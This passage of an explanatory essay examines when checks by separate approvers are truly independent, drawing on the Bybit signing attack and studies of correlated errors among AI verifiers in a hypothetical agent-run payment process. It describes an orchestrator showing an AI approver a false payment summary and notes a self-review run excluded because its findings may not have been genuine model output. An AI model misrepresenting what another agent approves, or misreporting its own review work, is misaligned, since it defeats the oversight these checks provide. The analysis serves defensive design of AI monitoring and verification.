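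Marc argues that the signers were careful and reviewed everything, and that the process was at fault. Zhou's account supports only part of this, since he skipped the one screen that the attackers hadn't falsified. Marc also has an interest in blaming the process, because he co-founded the company that makes a checking tool. Still, a process that depends on three busy executives interpreting strings of characters is likely to fail eventually.

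The three signers had separate identities, keys and judgment. Tracing each approval to the person behind it, as GitHub does for Copilot's changes, would have led to three authorized people. But all three relied on the same website to see what they were signing. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) identifies that website as the component the attackers compromised, and infers from outside Bybit that the signers had no second way to verify the transaction.

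Adding signers would have helped only if they had checked the transaction somewhere other than the website. Similarly, a second approver doesn't help if it misses the same problems as the first.

The weakness was known before the Bybit theft. According to CertiK, attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, also by making Safe's website display legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to the signers' devices.

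### Recomputing the transaction on another device

The usual remedy is for the signer to work out independently which hash the device should display:

1. The signer learns the intended destination, amount and type of operation from a source other than the signing website.
2. On a separate computer, the signer enters these details into a program that computes the hash.
3. The signer compares the result with the hash on the hardware wallet, character by character, and signs only if they match.

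At Bybit, the hash of the intended transfer would have differed from the hash shown on the device. A signer who can't read the transaction can still compare the two hashes, because that only requires checking whether two strings are identical.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Marc points out that a signer who copies the transaction data from the website into a separate decoder only confirms what the website already showed. Simulation tools, which predict a transaction's effects, have the same problem. CertiK says simulations failed to reveal the Radiant attack.

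A matching hash also doesn't prove that a transaction is safe. If Safe's server had stored the malicious version and the signer's tool had fetched the transaction details from there, the hashes would have matched. The signer would then have had to decode the transaction and recognise that it wasn't the intended transfer.

Phoning the other signers to compare devices wouldn't have exposed the switch either. All three had to sign the same transaction for their signatures to count, so their devices would have matched. The useful check is to compare what a device shows with the intended transfer.

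### What wallet makers and exchanges have adopted

Rivas and colleagues confirmed by testing that Safe now rejects a proposed transaction if its signature doesn't match its details. This check would have interfered with the script's last step, but they note that attackers who control the website can also change the page.

Tools for recomputing hashes have become easier to use. OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview* added a simple interface to an existing script in response to the Bybit theft and two earlier ones. Lido DAO's *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* describes a version that works entirely offline. Safe's current guide, updated in April 2026, recommends separate devices and several tools, and tells customers, "If you can't verify it, don't sign it." But the guide also treats a simulation opened from Safe's own page as a separate check, even though that simulation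 may get its data from the page the customer is trying to verify.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls checking every transaction on several devices an impossible burden, and recommends making transactions readable on the device's own screen. In May, Bruikman's *Clear Signing* (2026) announced an open standard for describing transactions in plain language, with contributors including Ledger, Trezor and MetaMask. A public registry stores the descriptions, independent reviewers vouch for them, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust. Zelcore, a wallet company, says that Ledger's registry covered more than 40 services in April, including Safe, but that transactions outside it remained unreadable on devices that depend on it.

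Ledger says its own Multisig product would have shown Bybit's signers the word "DELEGATECALL". This is a vendor's claim about a past attack, but it is plausible because the device would decode the data it was about to sign. But a registry of descriptions is also a shared component. If every signer's device uses the same wrong description, all the signers can be misled again, which is presumably why the standard includes independent review.

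There is less evidence that exchanges have changed how their signers check transactions. Bybit moved most of its funds out of Safe on the day of the theft. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) reports nine security audits and more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise the whole authorisation procedure, and Bybit uses multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly produce a signature without any of them holding the whole key. The announcement doesn't mention recomputing transactions on a separate device, though the supervisors may do this. Multi-party computation mainly protects keys, and the attackers never stole Bybit's keys.

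### When the orchestrator writes A's screen

In the payment process, the orchestrator can play the same role as Safe's website. Suppose that this time the supplier register still contains the supplier's real account number. Agent I prepares payment 311 with the forger's account number. The orchestrator then sends agent A a summary that describes payment 311 as a payment of the correct amount to the supplier's usual account. A looks up the usual account, finds that it matches the summary and approves payment 311. The payment system sends the money to the forger.

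In the earlier version of the fraud, A saw the number that the company was about to pay but checked it against a false register. Here A has correct evidence about the supplier but is reviewing a payment that nobody is going to make. Better data and a more capable model wouldn't help, and neither would A's separate account, which would correctly record that A had approved payment 311.

The mismatch can occur without an attacker. An orchestrator summarising a batch of 40 payments could leave one out, or agent I could correct a payment after the orchestrator had described it to A. In both cases, A would approve payment details it had never seen.

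A should therefore read the payment record directly from the payment system, using its own credentials and a connection that the orchestrator can't alter. If the orchestrator runs A's lookup tool and passes back the answer, A is like a signer who copies the website's data into a decoder. The payment system must also release only the exact payment that A reviewed, because the record could change after A reads it.

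This remedy is easier for agents than for people. A person tires long before the 54th field, but ordinary software, with no language model, can compare every field of every payment in a fraction of a second and never skips the check because a transfer looks routine.

Human signers have other advantages over agents, because they can draw on what they already know and contact other people. An Ethereum Foundation procedure has signers ask whether they expected the transaction and whether the coordinator confirmed it on a trusted channel. At Bybit, a signer with a device able to show the destination could have read it out and asked whether anyone recognised it, although comparing devices by phone wouldn't have prevented the theft. A can contact someone outside the process only if the company has given it a way. For example, the company could let A hold a payment and alert the treasury team through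 a channel that the orchestrator doesn't control.

A human signer also has a career and a reputation to protect, which should encourage care. A language model has no comparable stake, so a company can't rely on fear of the consequences to make A careful. But Zhou had as much to lose as almost anyone, and he still signed without checking the device. He later told The New York Times that he should have paid more attention to the company's defences.

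## Two approvals based on one data source

Once agent A reads payment 311 directly from the payment system, the orchestrator can't show it a false version, as the altered website did to Bybit's signers. Agent A still has to check the supplier register to see whether the account number on the payment belongs to the supplier. A cautious company might add a second approver that runs on a different model but checks the same register. Both approvers then see the real payment, but a false entry in the register misleads them both.

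The company could instead give A another source of information. Zheng and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare these two remedies. Their pilot exposed a faulty prompt in both of their verifiers.

### A different model or a different source

The benchmark has 48 types of task, twelve each from job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access management. In each, an agent proposes an action, such as restarting a failed job, that is safe only if certain facts hold when the action takes effect. The system offers three views of those facts:

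- The original view is the one the proposing agent read.
- The sibling view comes through a different interface but draws on the same upstream data.
- The independent view is a separate copy with its own update schedule. It lags behind 10% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues generated ten versions of each task and ran each version under six conditions, one without faults, for a total of 2,880 scenarios. In the faulty conditions, the hidden change made the action unsafe about half the time and was otherwise harmless, so a verifier couldn't do well just by rejecting everything that looked faulty.

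Two language models proposed the actions and two others, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, judged them. Every vote used two calls, and the action went ahead only if both approved. One call always used Qwen with the sibling view. The other used either Qwen or Phi, with either the sibling or the independent view. Since the number of calls never changed, the results separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the source.

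The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that each vote approved. It covers 849 unsafe proposals from 16 task types that the researchers had held back for testing.

| What had gone wrong | Same model, same source | New model only | New source only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original view was out of date | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| The original and sibling views were both out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
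| An update had only partly arrived | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| An earlier action might already have taken effect | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source was degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
| All faults together | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

Overall, a new source lowered the approval rate by 40.9 percentage points, and a new model lowered it by 11.3. The difference was largest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models reading that source approved 81.7% of the unsafe actions, and the rate fell to 7.3% when one of them read the independent view.

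When only the original view was out of date, even the same model caught most of the errors by reading the sibling view, which was still correct. So a second check of a shared source can catch mistakes in the first agent's copy, but not in the source.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple rule-based programs, whose own errors were unrelated by design, to test whether the earlier result arose only because Qwen and Phi make similar mistakes. Two such programs still approved 65.9% of the unsafe actions when they shared a source, and 22.8% when one had an independent source.

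Adding checks on the shared source also helped less than switching to an independent one. A single Qwen check on the sibling view let an unsafe action through in 33.2% of all test proposals, safe and unsafe, and a majority vote of three such checks did no better, at 33.3%. Two different models voting on that view lowered the rate to 27.8%, while a single Qwen check on the independent view lowered it to 16.5%.

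### Limits of the independent source

The independent view helped only when the fault had not affected it. When every source was degraded, two different models still approved 41.4% of the unsafe actions, even though one of them was reading the independent view. Under the same conditions, changing the source but not the model lowered the approval rate only slightly, from 87.4% to 80.5%.

Some of the second model's benefit may also have come from its strictness. Phi wrongly rejected 31.4% of safe actions when it read the sibling view and 62.8% when it read the independent one. A vote by both models with an independent source let through unsafe actions on 10.1% of proposals, but it safely completed only 27.5% of tasks. Using Qwen for both calls raised those figures to 14.7% and 45.3%.

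The verifiers were small models running on one laptop. A more capable model would probably make better use of the evidence, but it couldn't detect a change that its source doesn't show. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same four researchers, had models of different sizes propose actions from data that might be out of date. Gemma4-31B's proposals would have been unsafe 41.7% of the time, as often as those of Qwen3-4B, a model about an eighth of its size.

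In another test, the researchers took 240 questions about financial documents and corrupted the tables in some of them. Phi rejected every answer. Qwen approved more of the wrong answers when it read the correct table (20%) than when it read the corrupted one (17%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that an independent source matters only if the verifier is competent at the task. Ordinary software can easily compare two account numbers, but an approver that has to interpret a contract or a bank letter might not benefit from having the right document.

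Even with better evidence, the agents that proposed unsafe actions usually didn't correct them. Zheng and colleagues gave the proposing agents one chance to reconsider 192 unsafe proposals. The agents left 92.2% of them unsafe after seeing the sibling view and 69.8% after seeing the independent view. If agent A finds a mismatch, the company shouldn't just report it to agent I and let that agent decide whether to continue.

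The researchers also built a controller that chose which checks to run for each action, using information a real company could have, such as the age of the data. It let through an unsafe action in 1.9% of cases, safely completed 38.2% of tasks and referred 31.4% to a person, whom the benchmark assumed to be always right. But for two kinds of fault missing from its training data, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 16% and 26%. A company therefore can't assume that a mix of checks tuned on past errors will work against a new kind of fraud.

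### Facts that change after the check

An approver can correctly read an independent source and still approve a payment that is wrong by the time the money leaves. Suppose A confirms at 10:00 that the treasury team has verified the supplier's account. At 10:01 the real supplier calls to say it never changed banks, and the treasury team withdraws the verification. At 10:02 the payment system releases the money based on A's approval.

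Zheng and colleagues tested this problem on a working database. They ran 216 episodes under each of eight arrangements, with tasks such as changing a table's structure or restarting a failed job. In 36 episodes, a separate program changed the data after the last check and before the action. Every arrangement that relied only on the models' checks then carried out the same 12 unsafe actions, whether or not a model had read an independent source.

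The remedy is to repeat the check inside the write transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. The database tests the conditions and makes the change as one step, so no other program can alter the tested facts in between. The researchers compared three versions:

- A partial check that ran separately, just before the write, allowed 16 unsafe actions in those 36 episodes. It covered the state of the system and duplicate actions, but not whether somebody had approved the action.
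- The same partial check inside the write allowed nine, all involving conditions it didn't cover. The reduction from 16 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
- A full check inside the write allowed none, in these or any of the other 180 episodes. It also safely completed 81.0% of tasks, the joint highest share.

The researchers forced the change to happen at the worst moment, so these figures don't show how often it would happen in practice. When the timing was random, the change fell between check and action in four of 20 episodes. The live study also supports independent sources less strongly than the benchmark does. Votes on a shared source led to unsafe actions in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 5.6% for votes with an independent source, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

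For payments, the condition to check is often in a different table from the record being changed. The database marks payment 311 as released in the payments table, but the account's verification is in the supplier register. In the companion study, Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one program deleted a file while another added a reference to it. Even when the check included the second table, all 100 overlapping deletions were unsafe. When both programs had to lock the same record first, none were unsafe, and the lock added about 0.2 milliseconds. The payment system and anyone who edits the register would likewise have to lock the supplier's record before acting.

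A check inside the write also enforces only the conditions that someone has written down. The companion study included five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover, such as granting access based on an expired approval, and the check missed all five every time. If the company's rule requires a verified account but sets no time limit, a three-year-old verification will satisfy it.

More fundamentally, the database record determined whether a job in these experiments had failed, whereas the supplier register can be wrong about a supplier's bank account. The register can't be checked from within the system against the supplier's actual bank, which is the limit Clark and Wilson described. If it lists the forger's account number as verified, the database can check both the number and its verified status as part of the write and still release the money to the forger.

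### When another report adds nothing

The researchers built the benchmark's sources to be either shared or separate. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) asks more generally when another agent's report counts as new evidence. In one example, three analysts all predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has studied the firm's accounts, another has its bank payment data and the third has interviewed its suppliers. It is much weaker evidence if all three have read the same credit-rating report, however different their arguments sound.

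On Bara's definition, a new report adds nothing if someone who already has the earlier reports would learn nothing more from it about the question at hand. He writes this as

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where Θ is the unknown fact, R is the set of reports already received and Z is the new one. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here, Θ is whether the account belongs to the supplier, R is A's report that the number matches the register, and Z is the second approver's report of the same match. If both can be relied on to read the register correctly, Z adds nothing. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many.

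He then proves that nobody can reliably identify such reports by reading them. Suppose the account is equally likely to be genuine or false, each approver is right 70% of the time, and both say that it is genuine. There are two possibilities:

1. The second approver copied the first. Its answer adds nothing, and the probability that the account is genuine is 70%.
2. The approvers made separate enquiries with unrelated errors. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that the account is genuine is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.

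Both cases produce the same pair of reports, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. That answer will be off by at least 7 percentage points in at least one case. Knowing exactly how accurate the approvers are doesn't help, since the example already assumes that knowledge. An orchestrator that receives two approvals also needs to know what data each one was based on.

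### Thirty-two reports from one memo

It doesn't follow that a second reading of the same source is always worthless, since the first reader may have made a mistake. Bara works out the value of repeated readings when their errors follow a normal distribution and are all equally related. If ρ is the correlation between any two reports' errors, then m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With ρ = 0, ten reports are worth ten, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. Between these extremes, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, because further readings average out the readers' mistakes but not the error in the source.

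To test this, Bara had a small language model estimate the quarterly revenue of fictional companies from short memos. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth on the previous quarter. The memo's figures also differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, as a real source's might. A program then combined the model's reports into a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time.

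The range contained the true figure 94.0% of the time with one report on each of 300 companies, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same memo. The program treated every report as independent and narrowed the range with each one, although the memo's error remained.

The same program's range contained the true figure 92.7% of the time when the 16 reports came from 16 separate memos, compared with 40.0% when all 16 came from one memo, so the number of reports was not the problem in itself. A program that accounted for which reports shared a memo did much better than the first, and better still when it also accounted for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes.

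Bara's estimates imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.81 between reports on the same memo. By his formula, two such reports are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and 32 are worth about 1.2. This suggests that a second approver could add close to nothing when both approvers do the same task with the same document, though the exact value is uncertain because the figures come from one model and one kind of arithmetic problem.

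Comparing the wording of the reports didn't help. Bara tried a common method that groups similar texts and counts each group as one source. Rewording the explanations alone changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the real number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. He chose the wordings to make the task hard, so ordinary reports might be easier to sort. But two approvers built on different models will word their explanations differently, which could make them look more independent than they are.

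### Telling the model that the sources are the same

The company could instead tell the orchestrator, or a final approver, which reports share a source and let the model take this into account. How well this works depends on the model. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people. An older model, phi4, accepted 21% of them after one news report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. When told in a note that the reprints were all one wire story, phi4 still accepted 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it.

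A model can recognise that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether models recognised that two medical papers reported the same trial. GPT-5.5 did, yet in a separate task it counted the later paper as independent support in all 15 attempts. It treated exact repeats as adding nothing in all 45 attempts. In a payment process, the second approver's report is more like another paper on the same trial than an exact repeat.

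An instruction to count each source only once can also discard real evidence when two reports from one source contain different observations. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how closely the reports depended on one another. When the reports from a source had unrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without the count-once instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it in all 744 cases, and their probabilities had a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports had unrelated errors and better when they were copies.

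A payment system can require a particular kind of evidence for each fact, such as confirmation of the account from outside the register, regardless of how many approvers agree. This is simpler than asking a model to weigh related reports.

### The supplier register as the shared source

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $3 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2025. This type of fraud includes forged requests to change a supplier's bank details. The obvious place to check such a request is usually the supplier register, which accountants often call the vendor master file.

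Suppose that the forged email arrives on Monday and agent I updates the register that afternoon. On Tuesday, agent A compares payment 311 with the register, and the numbers match. The company can add a second check in several ways:

| Who makes the second check | What it consults | Result for the forged payment |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent using A's model | The register | Approves |
| An agent using a different model | The register | Approves |
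| An agent using a different model | A reporting database copied from the register every night | Approves |
| An agent using A's model | The receiving bank's record of who holds the account | Rejects, unless the account is in a matching name |

The reporting database is a sibling view of the same data. It has its own name, login and address, so an auditor could easily mistake it for a separate source. On Monday evening, before the nightly copy, it would still have shown the old account number, which would have exposed the change. By Tuesday it matches the register. A genuine change of bank would also have failed the check on Monday, so the company might have learned to ignore such mismatches.

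The check with the receiving bank already exists in Europe. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that it can't tell. The payee's bank gives this answer without ever having seen the company's register. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the service since 9 October 2025, and the ECB gives a deadline of 9 July 2027 for the rest of the EU.

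The bank's account-name check confirms who holds the account, but not that the supplier asked for the change. A forger who has opened an account in a similar company name may get a match or a near match. As with the payment record, A should receive the bank's answer directly, not through the orchestrator.

In the earlier arithmetic, 74 of the 200 bad payments got through, 60 of them because of false register entries. Adding a second approver that relied on the same register only reduced the total to 61. Suppose instead that A works alone but also checks with the receiving bank, which exposes 54 of the 60 false entries. Then only 20 bad payments get through. The 54 is an assumption, but the bank check would stop more bad payments than the second approver even if it exposed only 14 of the 60.

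A phone call to the supplier is another possible source. In its advice on email fraud, Wells Fargo tells customers to take contact details from their own system of record, such as the vendor master file, and never from the request. This defeats a forger who puts a false phone number in the email, as long as nobody has copied that number into the register. But the email might also introduce a new finance contact at the supplier. If agent I updates the phone number along with the account, an employee who follows the bank's advice will phone the forger.

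The payment system therefore needs a record of when the phone number entered the supplier register and where it came from. Listing only "supplier register" as the number's origin on the form that records the call is not enough. A company could also bar agent I from editing contact details, or refuse to use any number changed in the past 30 days.

### Two approvals in an audit log

The payment log shows that I's account submitted payment 311 and two other accounts approved it. This is good evidence that the approval procedure ran. The log doesn't show whether the approvers had two grounds for approval between them or only one, and by Bara's theorem an auditor can't always work this out from the approvals, even if each includes a full explanation.

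Auditors apply a similar principle to their own work. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence for US public companies, says that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside alone. When auditors rely on information the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness or test the controls over it. The standard doesn't govern how a company approves payments, but an auditor who follows it has good reason to ask who can change the supplier register before relying on a second approver that reads the register.

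To answer that question for one payment, the log needs the lineage of each approval, meaning the chain of sources behind it. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every tool attach to its result an identifier for the evidence, its upstream sources and the time of observation. Checks with the same lineage should then count as one, even if different models made them. For payment 311, the record might look like this:

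| Who approved | What they relied on | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Account number in the register | Agent I's update, from Monday's email |
| The second approver | Account number in the reporting database | The register, so also from Monday's email |
| A treasury employee | Phone call to the supplier | A number in the contract signed two years earlier |

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a rule that a program could apply to such a record. Two pieces of evidence count as independent only if the system can trace both to recognised original sources and those sources don't overlap. Agent A and the second approver fail because both trace back to the email. An approval with no known origin also fails, which is sensible because an agent could otherwise appear independent by losing its records.

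The rule depends on what counts as an original source. If the change of bank is genuine, the email and the phone call both come from the supplier, as they should, because the supplier knows its own bank details. To avoid accepting two messages that the same forger could have sent, the company should treat the mailbox and the phone line as the sources, and check that control of one doesn't give control of the other.

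Even a complete lineage record can't prove that sources are independent. Bara points out that sources with no recorded connection may still have a common cause, and that people can falsify the record. In the benchmark, the researchers supplied the lineage, so it was always correct. A company should at least have the payment system and the tools write the lineage, since an orchestrator that wrote it could mistakenly label the reporting database as a separate source.

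Approvers can also read different data and still share an interpretation of it. In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, Rovai (2026) describes a project that compared two catalogues of objects in orbit. Two programs using different technology both counted 932 disagreements between the catalogues about whether an object was still in orbit. The best later count was 220. Both programs had imported the same list of status codes, which led them to treat objects with codes such as "docked" as still in orbit.

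Rovai then asked three AI models to write an independent check of that count. Of the 75 programs they produced, 72 repeated the error. When the request included the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 programs still got it wrong. This was a single project with one kind of error, but a company could easily make a similar mistake with its suppliers. Suppose the register marks a supplier as "active" and both approvers take this to mean that somebody has verified its bank details. They can then approve the forged payment for the same wrong reason, even if they consult separate databases.

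## Whether a fresh session or a different model makes the checker independent

Software engineers studied the problem of separate checkers making the same mistake long before language models existed. To make critical software more reliable, some had several people write the same program separately, then ran every version and used the answer most versions gave. This technique, called N-version programming, relies on different programmers making different mistakes.

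In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before they ran all 27 on a million more.

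Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Based on their individual failure rates, about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

Programs from both universities shared faults. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, since the specification was clear on both points.

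Voting still reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson reported that groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for the average program. The published rates imply that the groups would have failed on roughly 0.0001% of cases if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested, though a NASA team later got the same result with 20 other programs.

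A company can try to make agent A independent of agent I by running A in a fresh session, without access to I's conversation, reasoning or conclusions (context isolation). It can also run A on a different model. Two experiments from 2026 tested both methods, and their results partly conflict.

### 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by the model Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviewers listed the errors they found in 900 sessions, divided equally among ten arrangements. Depending on the arrangement, the reviewer was Claude in the session where it had written the work, Claude in a fresh session, GPT-5.4, or one of two Gemini models.

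Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were planted with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. The fresh session scored 28.6% and self-review 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking Claude to check again in the same conversation gave 21.7%, the only result that differed significantly from the fresh session's.

Fresh sessions also found much the same errors as self-review. On average, both found 59.9% of the errors that either found, close to the 61.8% overlap between two self-review sessions. Removing the conversation apparently did little to change which errors Claude overlooked. The comparison isn't a pure test of context isolation, because the fresh session also lacked the user's original request.

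The result depends partly on which sessions are counted. In one of the three self-review runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run. Song also excluded 14 sessions with other models that had crashed or returned unreadable answers. With all sessions included, self-review scores 24.5%, but the gap is still not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Song considers the remaining same-model records unverified.

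An earlier report by Song found a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but it tested only the first of three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run and about 24% to 25% in the other two.

Adding a GPT-5.4 review seemed to help more than adding a second fresh Claude review. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference was significant, although both figures come from the top of the range across the runs.

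But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, didn't help either, as it scored 24.0% when it reviewed alone.

Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their misses had been independent, the two reviews together would have found about 96, but they found 85. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total only to 87.

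### 46 faulty programs

Sion and April, whose test harness wrongly blocked correct programs, got a better result for fresh sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built their three web services and wrote its own tests. The verifiers worked in fresh sessions and used either the same model or GPT-5.5. The researchers compared the tests by running them on 46 versions of reference programs, each with one fault.

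| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All 46 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh session | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The percentages are averages over five runs. The same-model verifier caught 11 faults more often than the builder did and one less often. This difference was significant, and the researchers had registered the hypothesis in advance. For equipment loans, both caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

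The builder wrote correct programs but did not test some of the subtler rules. In the first service, each payment request carries a key that stops a retry from creating a second payment, and the key must belong to the user. One faulty version tied the key to the user's login session instead. Another made the same mistake with the marker that records a user's place in a long list. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the fresh verifier caught them in six of ten cases.

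The fresh Claude verifier caught 13 of the 46 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 caught no fault more often than the Claude verifier. Repairing the harness raised GPT-5.5's overall catch rate only to about 87%, and the Claude verifier's to 96%. Sion and April concluded that giving the checker a fresh context improved the evidence more than using a different model.

### Why the experiments disagree

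The fresh verifier in Sion and April's experiment also used about 126,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) on top of the builder's own work. The builder had to write a program and its tests, while the verifier only had to write tests. It wrote them first from the specification and then with access to the code. It also received faulty versions of the program that its tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. A builder with the same extra time and feedback might have caught more faults in its original session.

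A verifier that worked only from the specification still caught 90.6% of the faults, so the feedback doesn't explain everything. The detailed specification may have helped, since the verifier could turn each requirement into a test. Song's fresh reviewer received only the finished work. A fresh session that Song also gave the original request scored just 23.8%, but a request to write a tutorial or script usually contains much less to check than ten written requirements.

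The results on using a different model conflict less than they seem to. Song's clearest gain came from adding a GPT review to a Claude review, whereas Sion and April compared one verifier with the other and never combined the two models' tests. When Song compared single reviewers, GPT-5.4 scored higher than a fresh Claude session, but the difference was not significant.

Neither experiment can separate a model's independence from its ability. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens as a verifier, little more than half as many as Claude, so it may have written less thorough tests. A company that replaces approver A's model with one from another developer may therefore get an approver that makes different mistakes but also more of them. Keeping the first model and adding the second avoids this risk, but it requires another review and probably causes more wrong refusals.

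### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard with more answer choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

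Models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If the company upgrades both I and A to better models, they will probably make fewer mistakes, but A may recognise a smaller share of I's remaining mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. An approver that works out for itself which account to charge for an invoice could approve I's mistake in the same way.

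These agreement rates don't show how often two models are wrong at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

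Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula Bara used for repeated reports, that makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and two votes equivalent to about 1.4. The best single model matched or beat the majority vote on all three sets of questions.

Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a model could be "wrong" just by reading one differently from most people. Comparing two account numbers leaves less room for interpretation, but deciding whether a supplier's letter authorises a change of bank is closer to Kohli's task.

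Different models can also lack the same knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted violations of published industry rules in five short programs and had four AI tools review each program five times. One program swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q missed the swap every time, and Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule. Only Gemini caught it, in all five reviews. All four tools missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every review.

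The programs were few and Zietsman chose obscure rules on purpose, so the miss rates don't apply to ordinary work. The aviation example shows how a different model can help, since Gemini apparently knew something the others didn't. But no public model is likely to know a rule that exists only in the company's payment policy. In an earlier trial, comments in the code had accidentally stated the rules, and Zietsman removed them because the reviewer could simply compare the code with the comments. That accident suggests the payment company could remedy this by including the policy in A's instructions.

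### The ceiling on repeated checks

A payment system usually releases money only if every approver accepts, rather than by the majority vote Kohli used. Han (2026) analyses this kind of check in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In Han's model, each error has its own probability α of getting past one check. α might be close to 0 for an obviously wrong payment amount, and it is 1 for an error the approver can't recognise.

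Han defines the correlation between two verdicts on the same error as

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

where ᾱ is the average of α over all errors and Var(α) measures how much it varies. If every error has the same chance of passing, ρ is 0 and a second check is as useful as the first. If each error either always passes or never does, ρ is 1 and the second check only repeats the first.

If an error has probability α of passing one check, it passes k checks with probability αᵏ. The first few checks catch most of the easy errors and leave the ones the approver tends to miss, so each further check removes a smaller share of what remains.

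Take the 200 bad payments from the earlier examples and an approver that misses 20 of them. In one case, each bad payment has the same 10% chance of passing. In the other, ten bad payments always pass because they fall in the approver's blind spot, and the remaining 190 each have a chance of about 5.3%, which accounts for the other ten misses. The expected number that gets through is:

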